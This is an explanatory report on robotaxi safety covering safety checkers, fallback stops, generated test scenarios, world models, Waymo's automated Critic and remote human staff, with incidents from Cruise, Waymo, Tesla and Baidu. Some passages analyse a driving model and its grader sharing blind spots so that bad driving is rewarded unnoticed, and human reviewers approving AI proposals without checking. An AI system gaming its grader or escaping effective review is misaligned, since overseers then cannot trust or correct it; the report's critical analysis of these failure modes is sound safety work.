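In the RSS example, a car following at 45 metres has almost 5 metres to spare. If its perception software measures the gap as 45 metres when it is really 35, the checker does the arithmetic correctly but approves a gap that is about 5 metres too short. A checker that used the Cruise robotaxi's wrong estimate of where the articulated bus ended would have failed in the same way.

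Separate sensors help with such errors, but they cannot detect a person who is completely hidden. A checker could assume that somebody may step out from behind every parked van. If that person could appear 5 metres ahead, and the car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car could go no faster than 5.3 metres per second (12 mph) to stop in time. On a street lined with parked vans, that limit would apply the whole way. Developers therefore have to decide which unlikely events to leave out of the guarantee, and an unforeseen scenario may be one of them.

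### Rules that drivers sometimes have to break

Suppose a wreck blocks the lane and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. A human driver would wait for a gap and go around. A checker that strictly forbids crossing the line would keep the robotaxi behind the wreck, however accurate the model's analysis of the situation. Unusual situations require exceptions to traffic rules more often than ordinary ones do, so a strict checker may reject the model's recommendation when it is most valuable.

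One answer is to rank the rules, so that the car can break a less important rule to follow a more important one. Pal uses six levels, from most to least important: human life, collision avoidance, pedestrians and emergency vehicles, traffic law, progress along the route, and comfort. The car may break a traffic law only for one of the three levels above it, so it may swerve across a solid line to avoid a crash. But a car waiting behind a wreck is in no danger, so it may not cross the line, because doing so would only help it make progress, which ranks below traffic law.

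Patronus gets around this by allowing a deadlock plan to switch off the lane restriction and creep past at 1.5 metres per second. That is sensible, but it contradicts the ranking of rules. People accept small violations to make progress when the risk is low enough, and a fixed ranking does not capture that judgement.

The exception also needs a safety check. At 1.5 metres per second, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 20 metres in the oncoming lane. A vehicle approaching at 15 metres per second would travel 200 metres in that time. The checker should therefore confirm that the road is clear for at least that far, or the robotaxi should pass more quickly. Engineers can write this condition for wrecks because they anticipate them. For an obstacle that nobody has anticipated, they must either rely on the model's judgement or leave the car where it is.

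### When stopping is the wrong response

When a checker rejects every available plan, it usually stops the car. Pal notes that a stop fits SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition but "is not always the least harmful choice". Two events show how hard it is to choose one fallback for every situation.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over while she was underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and badly injured her, and the authorities suspended Cruise's permit (The Mercury News, 2024). Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

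According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, which draws on press reports, a driverless Waymo became stranded on a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station on November 17, 2026. The gates were down and a train was approaching, so the stationary car needed to move. It reversed through the gate arm to clear the tracks, damaging the barrier, and no train hit it. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* for the public broadcaster KPBS, confirms an incident at a San Diego trolley station. Local transport officials responded to it, and to the freeway ban, by calling for greater local control.

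The Machine Record does not report why the car stopped or whether the software or remote staff decided to reverse. Either way, a checker would have kept the car on the tracks if it had an absolute rule against driving through a lowered barrier, or if it responded to danger by holding the brakes.

At least two other such events occurred in 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*, a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks on January 7 and stopped as a train approached. Its passenger got out, and the car then continued along the tracks near another train. In March, ABC News' *Waymo vehicle stops inside railway crossing gate* (2026) showed an empty car in Austin stopped between the gate and the tracks while a train went past.

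Waymo defended the Austin stop in The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*, saying the car had acted conservatively and made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks. A checker that tested only for a collision with the train would have passed the stop. But Waymo also said the car was approaching at 22 mph and began to slow about 13 metres before the gate. The gate seems to have been a better place to stop, and the car could have stopped there by braking at 3.7 metres per second squared, less than the 6 used for firm braking in earlier examples.

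Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. Waymo acknowledged that its cars had contributed to gridlock during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 by stopping for longer than usual, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A checker shared by many cars may reject all their plans for the same reason, causing them to block the same streets.

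### Checking the fallback as well as the plan

A better checker would consider where the car will be if it has to stop. Human drivers learn not to enter a railway crossing until there is room for their car on the far side. Software can apply the same rule by measuring the free space beyond the tracks before it approves a plan to cross. The rule is simple enough to verify, and it would prevent a car from getting stuck on the tracks behind a queue. It would not help if the car broke down on the crossing or failed to detect the tracks.

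Pal plans to replace the automatic stop with a search for the least harmful option when a car is already in trouble. The software would first compare the most important rule each option would break, then the braking each would need, which is v²/(2d) for a car at speed v with an obstacle d metres ahead. On the San Diego crossing, this method should favour breaking the barrier over waiting for the train. In the Cruise crash, it should have favoured staying still, but only if the car had detected the woman underneath it.

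A car may not correctly identify what it has hit, so a safer rule after an impact might be to stay put until a person has checked. Similarly, a Waymo car that detects abnormal force makes a controlled stop while remote specialists review its sensor data, according to InsideEVs. A rule to stay put would still need an exception for a car stopped on railway tracks.

Pal also proposes requiring more evidence for riskier actions. Slowing and stopping would need no confirmation, small movements within the lane would have to be physically feasible, and accelerating or crossing lane markings would need support from the conventional software. This would avoid many needless vetoes, but it would also let the car stop on a railway crossing without confirmation, so the risk level should depend on the location as well as the action.

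Another planned change would prevent the car from acting on old advice. The software would calculate the soonest that any nearby road user could reach the car, and discard the model's answer if it took longer than that. For example, a vehicle 40 metres away that is closing at 10 metres per second and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared could reach the car in 3.1 seconds. The software could still use an answer that took 0.15 seconds, but would discard one that took 10.9 seconds, the median for Patronus.

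Where no checker is good enough yet, an operator can keep its cars away from the hazard. Waymo temporarily stopped sending its cars over railroad crossings after the Austin event, according to MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss*. By November, either the pause had ended or it did not cover San Diego. A permanent ban would reduce the risk at crossings, but it would force detours in any city with railway lines through its centre, and the cars would still have to recognise every crossing missing from their maps.

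## Does generating rare scenarios before deployment help?

Operators can only keep their cars away from hazards they know about. Before deployment, developers can use generative models to look for unknown hazards. The models generate unusual situations, render them as sensor data and score how the driving software responds. At this stage, the models can run for hours on a scene, people can review the output, and mistakes don't hurt anyone. In published tests, training on generated scenes has reduced simulated collisions, sometimes by about half. There is much less evidence that cars that pass such tests will handle surprises on real roads.

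### Writing scenarios in words

*ChatScene* (2024) describes an early system that turns written descriptions into simulator tests. A language model describes a dangerous traffic scene and splits the description into parts, such as where each vehicle starts and how it behaves. The system looks up each part in a database that pairs descriptions with code, then runs the retrieved code in the CARLA simulator. Fine-tuning driving models on these scenes reduced their collision rates by 9%.

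In *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models* (2024), Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues tried to cover more than conflicts between vehicles. They had GPT-4o build a tree in which each path describes a rare scenario, such as a deer running onto the road or a fallen tree. Another language model suggested further scenarios, and GPT-4o changed the tree if no branch covered them. The team then removed the branches that CARLA could not represent, and a language model chose the map, weather, starting positions and movements for the rest.

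This last step limits what such a system can test. If a language model generates a scene with a wheelchair user chasing a duck, the scene is useful only if the simulator has a wheelchair and a duck that move realistically.

Newer systems can produce far more scenarios. *AgentDrive* (2026) offers 300,000. These vary by seven factors, including road layout, driver behaviour and traffic density, but people chose the factors in advance.

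Other recent work focuses on making the scenarios valid. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts a formal specification of what must happen and when. Conventional software checks the draft, works out which vehicle may cause the danger and when the tested car should respond, and checks the finished scene. Of the 204 accepted scenes, 203 passed a validity check by separate software. When the team removed the step that fixes the order of events, 41% of the cut-ins became collisions with a car that had not yet reacted. A developer could learn little from those collisions about how well the car responds.

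Public driving data can represent 16 of the types of pre-crash situation on an NHTSA list, and the method produced valid scenes for 11 of them. These types are already known, so even covering all of them would leave out situations that nobody has listed.

### Searching for one planner's weaknesses

A developer can also search for scenes in which a particular planner fails. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses several language-model agents to look for collisions within a fixed testing budget, while avoiding near-duplicate failures.

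*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) used the planner to guide the search for safety-critical scenes. The researchers copied the part of the planner's network that chooses the trajectory and gave the copy the positions of road users instead of camera images. Their software could then calculate, without rendering video, how small changes in another car's steering and acceleration would affect the risk of a collision. It searched for attacks that differed in timing and angle.

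For each attack, a solver searched for an escape route that kept the car at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. It discarded the 15% of attacks that had no such route. A video generator then rendered 50 of the remaining scenes, and the team trained the planner to take the escape routes.

In closed-loop tests, collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another planner, DiffusionDrive. The test simulator reconstructed its scenes from real recordings instead of using the video generator, so the planners did not improve just by learning that generator's quirks.

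The training helped a planner much less when the search had not targeted it. When DiffusionDrive trained on scenes from the search that targeted SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. A developer may therefore need to repeat the search whenever the planner changes substantially.

This kind of search suits many of the failures in Waymo's recalls better than inventing bizarre scenes does. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, much as Waymo's cars had detected the school buses they passed. A search aimed at the software release that caused the school-bus fault might have found the fault.

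### Generating what the sensors would record

A planner that uses images needs more than the positions of the vehicles. World models generate what the car's sensors would record as the scene unfolds. Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos, so it can depict events that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images.

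Engineers can control the simulated car's actions and the layout of the road and its users, and they can use text to change conditions such as weather. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have collected. Waymo's examples of generated scenarios include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

Waymo published no figures on how much the model improves its driving. About two months after it showed the flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars failed to stop for floodwater, in the incident that led to the May recall. Being able to generate a flood is evidently not enough, because engineers also have to test the software on the right kind of flood and road, notice any bad decision and correct it.

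*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains how a world model works in a closed-loop test. Each time the car moves, the simulator makes a simplified drawing of the new situation, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns the drawing into realistic camera images, using a text description of the conditions and its own earlier images to keep the scene consistent. NVIDIA has since renamed the system Cosmos-Dreams, according to Pal.

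Engineers can add an object that is missing from driving logs, such as an animal, by editing it into the opening image of a video. OmniDreams then generates the rest of the video, inferring how the object will move. The result may look convincing even if a real animal would behave differently, so a car that avoids the generated animal might not avoid a real one.

### Grading the driving automatically

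Waymo says it drives tens of billions of miles in simulation, far more than people could watch, so it uses an automated system called the Critic to look for bad driving in simulations and road logs. The Critic checks safety, compliance with traffic law and comfort, and engineers handle the most complex cases.

In Waymo's account, the process has several steps:

1. The Critic flags a poor decision from a driverless trip.
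2. Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them to train the driving model.
3. The company tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
4. A separate safety review decides whether to release the software.

The Critic also supplies rewards and penalties when the driving model learns by trial and error in simulation.

This makes it practical to search for problems on a scale human reviewers could not manage. But Waymo has not published how many known failures the Critic misses or how often engineers reject its findings. If the June 2026 fix for construction zones went through this process, testing in simulated closures missed the problem that cars would still enter closed lanes in October.

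### How much does the training help?

Some generated training data starts with video of a real event. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes video from a single front camera and generates the side views that a multi-camera driving model needs. After NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 was trained on such data, its collision rate in simulated rare events fell from 58.8% to zero, the same as with real side views.

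Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories accounted for most of that improvement, reducing the collision rate to 11.1%. The published percentages suggest that the test covered only about 18 scenes, so the rare-event data may have prevented collisions in just two of them.

*RiskStage* (2026) reports smaller gains from dangerous variants of recorded scenes. The table compares the results, using the 11.1% figure as the starting point for Alpamayo-R1.

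| Study | Driving model | Change in collision rate | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatScene* | Several models trained by reinforcement learning | 9% reduction | Simulation in CARLA |
| Seyam and colleagues | SparseDrive | 28.0% to 12.2% | Closed-loop |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | 37.5% to 19.2% | Closed-loop |
| *RiskStage* | Three end-to-end planners | 9% to 12% lower | Open-loop |
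| Liu and colleagues | Alpamayo-R1 | 11.1% to 0% | Closed-loop |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but they all show that training a planner on generated scenes can make it better at handling the kinds of danger in those scenes. None measured crashes on public roads.

A larger share of dangerous scenes in the training data does not always make a planner drive better. In RiskStage, the planners had the fewest open-loop collisions when all the added data came from dangerous scenes, but they drove best in closed loop when only 25% or 50% of it did. This may be because planners that train too much on attacks start to expect them in ordinary traffic.

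### Realistic pictures, unrealistic endings

A world model can generate convincing images and still predict the wrong outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traces this to the training data. Driving datasets contain very few crashes because the drivers who record them usually brake or swerve in time, so a world model trained on them learns to predict that dangerous situations end safely.

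The researchers gave each world model an image from half a second before impact in 100 real crash videos, along with the path the car actually took. Vista and GEM, two existing models, generated a collision for only 9% and 12% of the crashes. In many of the other generated videos, the car slowed down or stopped instead of following the given path. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

The team trained a new model on both crash videos and ordinary driving, and it generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated false collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the crash dataset and in no more than 1% of clips from a standard driving dataset. The new model had an advantage because its training and test crashes came from the same collection, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

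The bias also affected decisions in tests with a real van and a pedestrian dummy. Software used each world model to predict what would happen if the van braked or continued, then chose the option with the better predicted outcome. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the software chose to brake every time with the new model, but in only 30% of cases with Vista. A developer who tested a planner inside Vista could likewise conclude that dangerous driving was safe.

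OmniDreams is less exposed to this problem because the simulator usually controls where other road users go and OmniDreams only renders them. Its results then depend on how realistically those road users behave in the simulator.

### Does the simulator agree with the road?

Waabi tests its simulator by comparing how its vehicle drives in matching real and simulated situations. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. Comparing the two is the right kind of test, but it requires a real drive. Waabi can record one in ordinary traffic or a staged event, but hardly in a tornado. A high average could also hide large errors in a few rare scenes.

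Wayve has made a similar claim about its world model, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says its simulated tests closely mirror real driving and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. Rejecting fewer tests suggests the scenes have fewer obvious faults, which is easier to achieve than correctly predicting when the car will crash.

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. It ran four driving models through 501 scenes in both simulators, and the models ranked in the same order. Three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so most of that order was easy to predict. As in its test of Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path. The result is good evidence that the two simulators give similar results for ordinary manoeuvres, but it is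 little evidence about large swerves or events that nobody recorded.

OmniDreams's images stayed much more realistic than NuRec's at greater distances from the recorded path. But the crash videos show that realistic images do not guarantee a realistic outcome.

An error in the simulator also matters more when the car passes a test than when it fails. Engineers can examine a failure and discard the scene if it is impossible, but they may not check a pass, even if the car passed only because an oncoming lorry disappeared from the scene. Generated scenes are therefore better for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

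### How often would it happen?

To turn test results into an estimate of risk, developers need to know how common each situation is. If situation i occurs f_i times per mile and the car fails in a share p_i of cases, then:

failures per mile = Σ f_i × p_i

Simulation can estimate how likely a car is to fail in a given scenario (p_i), but not how often that scenario occurs (f_i). Suppose a car mishandles 0.1% of a certain type of cut-in and half of its encounters with elephants. If the cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles and an elephant appears once every 10 billion miles, the cut-ins cause 200 times as many failures, even though the car is far more likely to fail when it encounters an elephant.

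Road logs can show how often common events happen, but for an event they have never recorded, they give only an upper limit on its frequency. A situation absent from Waymo's 271 million driverless miles could still arise as often as once every 90 million miles, or about twice a year at the fleet's current mileage. A developer who has generated 1,000 unfamiliar scenes cannot tell from the scenes alone which deserve attention first.

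### When the same model sets and marks the test

Waymo's driving model, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength because an improvement to the foundation model can benefit all three. However, sharing a foundation model may also give them the same gaps.

If the foundation model has not learned what a police traffic break means, the simulator might generate patrol cars that drive slowly for no reason, and the driving model would learn to overtake them. The Critic might then reward it for making progress. All three would share the same error, so engineers would see no failure to investigate.

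Koopman raised this concern with Axios, calling the arrangement "AI talking to AI" and asking where the ground truth was. Cummings said that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models was "the ultimate in hubris" and predicted that it would lead to deaths.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows why her criticism has some merit. Xiaomi trained a planner inside its world model and reported fewer collisions, but it also used the world model to build the test, so some of the improvement could come from the planner learning how that model behaves. The objection is weaker for Seyam and colleagues, who trained and tested with different renderers. It is also weaker for NVIDIA, because the driving model it built from OmniDreams ranked first in NuRec as well.

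Waymo answered the critics by pointing to its crash record, but no one can tell from that record how much simulation contributes. A better answer is that Waymo does not rely on simulation alone. The Critic also examines real trips, and riders and communities report problems it may have missed. Waymo itself warns that simulations may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations, and something close to this happened in the Wisconsin tests.

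Waabi replies that driving more miles is not a realistic alternative, because the most dangerous events are too rare. This is a strong argument for using simulation to find and fix faults, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. Urtasun herself told Axios that developers should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on it.

### Preparing in advance or responding on the road

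Generating scenarios before deployment avoids the main weaknesses of using a generative model in real time. Developers can use a model too large and slow for a car, compare several answers and discard the bad ones. They can also train the fast planner for dangers that leave no time to reason, such as the ball rolling into the road. Discovering a hazard also removes it from SOTIF's Area 3.

But some surprises will remain. Suppose Waymo's fleet meets four a week, and scenarios generated before deployment have prepared the cars for 90% of them. The fleet would still meet about 20 a year that it wasn't prepared for. The generated scenarios might have improved the cars' general responses, but nobody would have checked how the cars respond to those particular events.

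A model on board the vehicle could help with some of the scenarios missed before deployment, even if it is similar to the model that failed to generate them. Interpreting a scene is easier than thinking of it unprompted. A model asked for 10,000 hazards might never suggest a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck, yet describe the scene correctly when shown a picture.

Developers could measure this advantage using unexpected events from fleet logs. For each event, they would check whether the generator had already produced something similar and whether an on-board model interpreted the scene correctly and in time. The share of events that the generator missed but the on-board model interpreted correctly and in time would show how much real-time use adds to generating scenarios before deployment.

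## What can remote human staff do when the car is unsure?

A car whose software cannot interpret a scene can request help from remote staff. They are useful when the problem lasts for many seconds and affects only a few cars at once. They respond too slowly to prevent an imminent crash, and a car never contacts them if its software misinterprets the scene with high confidence. A citywide emergency can also produce more requests than they can answer.

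### Advising, driving and taking over

People can back up an ADS in several ways, which place different demands on them.

| Arrangement | Where the person is | Who steers and brakes | When the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Elsewhere | The ADS | When the car asks |
| Remote driving | Elsewhere | The person | Continuously, while in control |
| Safety driver | In the car | The ADS, until the person takes over | On noticing a problem |
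| Level 3 handover | In the car | The ADS, then the person | After an alert |

A safety driver has to watch the road for hours in case the system makes a mistake. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, and mistakes become rarer as the ADS improves. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, but may have only a few seconds after an alert to work out what is happening.

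Remote assistance largely avoids both problems because the staff member gets a specific question, usually from a car that has stopped or slowed down. But they join partway through and may know little about what happened before.

### What happens in one call

Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026: the driverless-truck maker Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

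When a Waymo car is unsure, it sends a request, and software matches the request with an available agent certified to handle that type of request. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle. The agent replies and returns to a pool to wait for the next car. The car's automated driving system can reject the advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

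Zoox's remote staff can see and hear what the automated driving system detects, and see its planned next move. A Motional car sends a proposed plan with its request for help. The remote agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

Waymo's median transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time an agent needs to review the scene and reply. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but 150 metres in 5 seconds, so the agent's thinking time matters much more than the distance to the centre. Waymo doesn't rely on staff to avoid collisions, and its cars resolve most requests for help before an agent answers.

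The companies' cars are designed to reach a safe state by themselves, for example by pulling over, if nobody answers or the connection fails. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

Staff also respond after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

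### What the companies disclosed

The letters and follow-up answers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* allow a partial comparison.

| Company | Location of staff | Can staff drive the car? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
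| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo's recovery tool lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at fixed steering angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

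Training and working hours also vary between companies. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request, using recordings of real events, and recertifies them every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the letters compares error rates under different schedules.

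All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The drop suggests its software has improved at passing obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of interaction became more common.

### How many people does a fleet need?

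The average number of staff busy at any moment is:

staff busy = cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road and each request takes one minute.

| Each car asks once every | Requests per minute | Staff busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 25 | 25 |
| 43 minutes | 70 | 70 |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 600 |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Waymo told Markey that its ratio of staff to cars was confidential, but these figures imply about 43 cars per agent. That many agents would be plenty if each car asked for help once every two hours, but far too few if cars asked every time a novelty monitor raised an alarm, because current monitors raise so many false alarms.

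If the cars ask for help independently of one another, the workload is steady. With an average of 25 staff busy, the number would usually stay between about 20 and 30, and would almost never reach 70. An operator can therefore serve a large fleet with few spare staff.

Unusual events break this assumption because they affect many cars at once. Suppose requests arrive at 100 a minute for half an hour, and 70 agents can answer 70 a minute. The backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 900, so the last car in the queue waits about 13 minutes. Waiting cars may also block others, which then send requests too.

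### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described its cars' response in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account.

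Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff and wait for it before proceeding. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and increased its efforts to park its cars or return them to depots.

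Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some unrelated to dark signals. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled cars. That appears to be the number of stops, since one car could stop several times.

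The delays affected emergency services. Firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 PM had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. A second car blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 PM, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 PM, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

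The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that staff recorded only some of the problems because they had more urgent work, and that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension didn't clear the cars that were already stuck.

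### Why did the requests overwhelm the staff?

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to a statement by Waymo (2025). Even if every crossing had taken a minute of staff time and all had happened between noon and 5:55 PM, they would have kept only about 20 people busy on average, which a team of 70 could probably have managed. The requests must have been concentrated in a short period, taken much longer than a minute, or needed a certification that few agents on duty had. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

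Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is less clear, because the cars' software generated the requests for confirmation and made the cars wait. Asking for confirmation is sensible when one signal fails, but it can block the streets when hundreds fail, even though the cars can cross most of the intersections without help.

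Another difficulty, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, is that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release them in a particular order. That is hard if each request goes to a different agent who deals with only one car. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, Axios reported, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. In March 2026, it told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency, but it would not say how many people it had added.

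These changes should help in the next power cut but may help less in an earthquake, when cars could need help with rubble, damaged bridges and crowds in the road. The city also found that the hotline had failed earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

A failure in the cars' systems can cause a similar surge. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune. Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, according to Caixin Global (2026). A reporter quoted by ForkLog (2026) said one passenger needed half an hour to reach a company representative. A quick answer may not get the car moving after such a failure, so the operator also needs people nearby who can retrieve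 it.

### When the person makes the mistake

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus on January 12, 2026, after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The empty car was approaching from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

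These findings are preliminary and don't explain why the agent answered wrongly. But the car had stopped correctly and moved only after the agent replied, so the answer very probably contributed to the violation.

Markey's office criticises Waymo for using overseas staff without US driving licences, and asks whether this agent had a US licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence that staff abroad do worse. Delay is also unlikely to explain the agent's reply, because the stop arms were still out after it.

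The Austin case exposes a weakness in all seven companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist itself. In Austin, the car requested help because it could not confidently identify what it had detected, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

The car could instead have combined the answer with its own estimate. Suppose it is 90% confident that a bus is loading, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is:

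(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That chance is much too high for the car to drive on, since waiting does little harm and passing could kill a child. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 0.4% if their errors were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear image might well make the same mistake.

Remote staff can make more direct errors when they drive the car themselves. Electrek (2026) reports three crashes of Tesla robotaxis while a remote operator was driving, including one in Houston. In the other two, an operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Both happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

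Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff drive remotely, so all three crashes could be rare exceptions. The company also did not answer Markey's question about crashes involving remote staff in its March 2026 letter, although two had already happened. They became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, which is enough to hit a fence. Tesla's speed limit makes such crashes less severe but doesn't improve the operator's view of the curb.

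### Would a generated summary help?

A generative model could write a short summary for the agent, such as "The car has stopped behind a patrol car that is weaving across the freeway." This would give the agent some of the context they lack from joining late. If summaries cut the average time per request from 60 seconds to 30, the same staff could handle twice as many requests.

A bad summary could also lead the agent to the wrong answer, since vision-language models can overlook important parts of a scene. An agent told only that the car was behind a slow vehicle might approve overtaking, especially with other cars waiting.

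The same risk exists whenever a car proposes a plan for a person to approve. Suppose 98% of the proposals are good. An agent who approved all of them without looking would be right 98% of the time, and fast. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, so this agent might score well while adding no protection.

None of the seven letters reports an experiment on summaries or on how often staff defer to a proposal. A company could run one using recorded events, which Waymo already uses for training. Some agents would see only the video, and others would also see a summary, sometimes a deliberately wrong one. If the second group made many more errors on the events with wrong summaries, the time saved might not justify the added errors. Asking agents for their own answer before showing them the summary might reduce the problem, though it would also save less time.

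A model might be more useful for grouping requests. During a power cut, it could combine requests from 200 cars with the same problem and let one staff member set a rule for the whole area. This would prevent a long queue, but a wrong rule would affect 200 cars instead of one, so a second person should check it.

An on-board model could also answer some questions without contacting staff, even when the mobile network is down. But in Austin, the car should have kept waiting rather than act on any single uncertain answer from a person or a model.

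### Police and fire crews

Emergency crews often need a robotaxi to move when nobody at the company knows what is happening. In San Francisco, firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they try to speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes time, and a crew may have to go through all of them during a fire.

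The first step depends on the car understanding gestures, which was the subject of one of Waymo's November recalls. The later steps depend on someone answering, and staff are hardest to reach during a major emergency, when crews need them most. During the power cut, a dispatcher waited most of an hour to reach someone. Since July 2026, California law has required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

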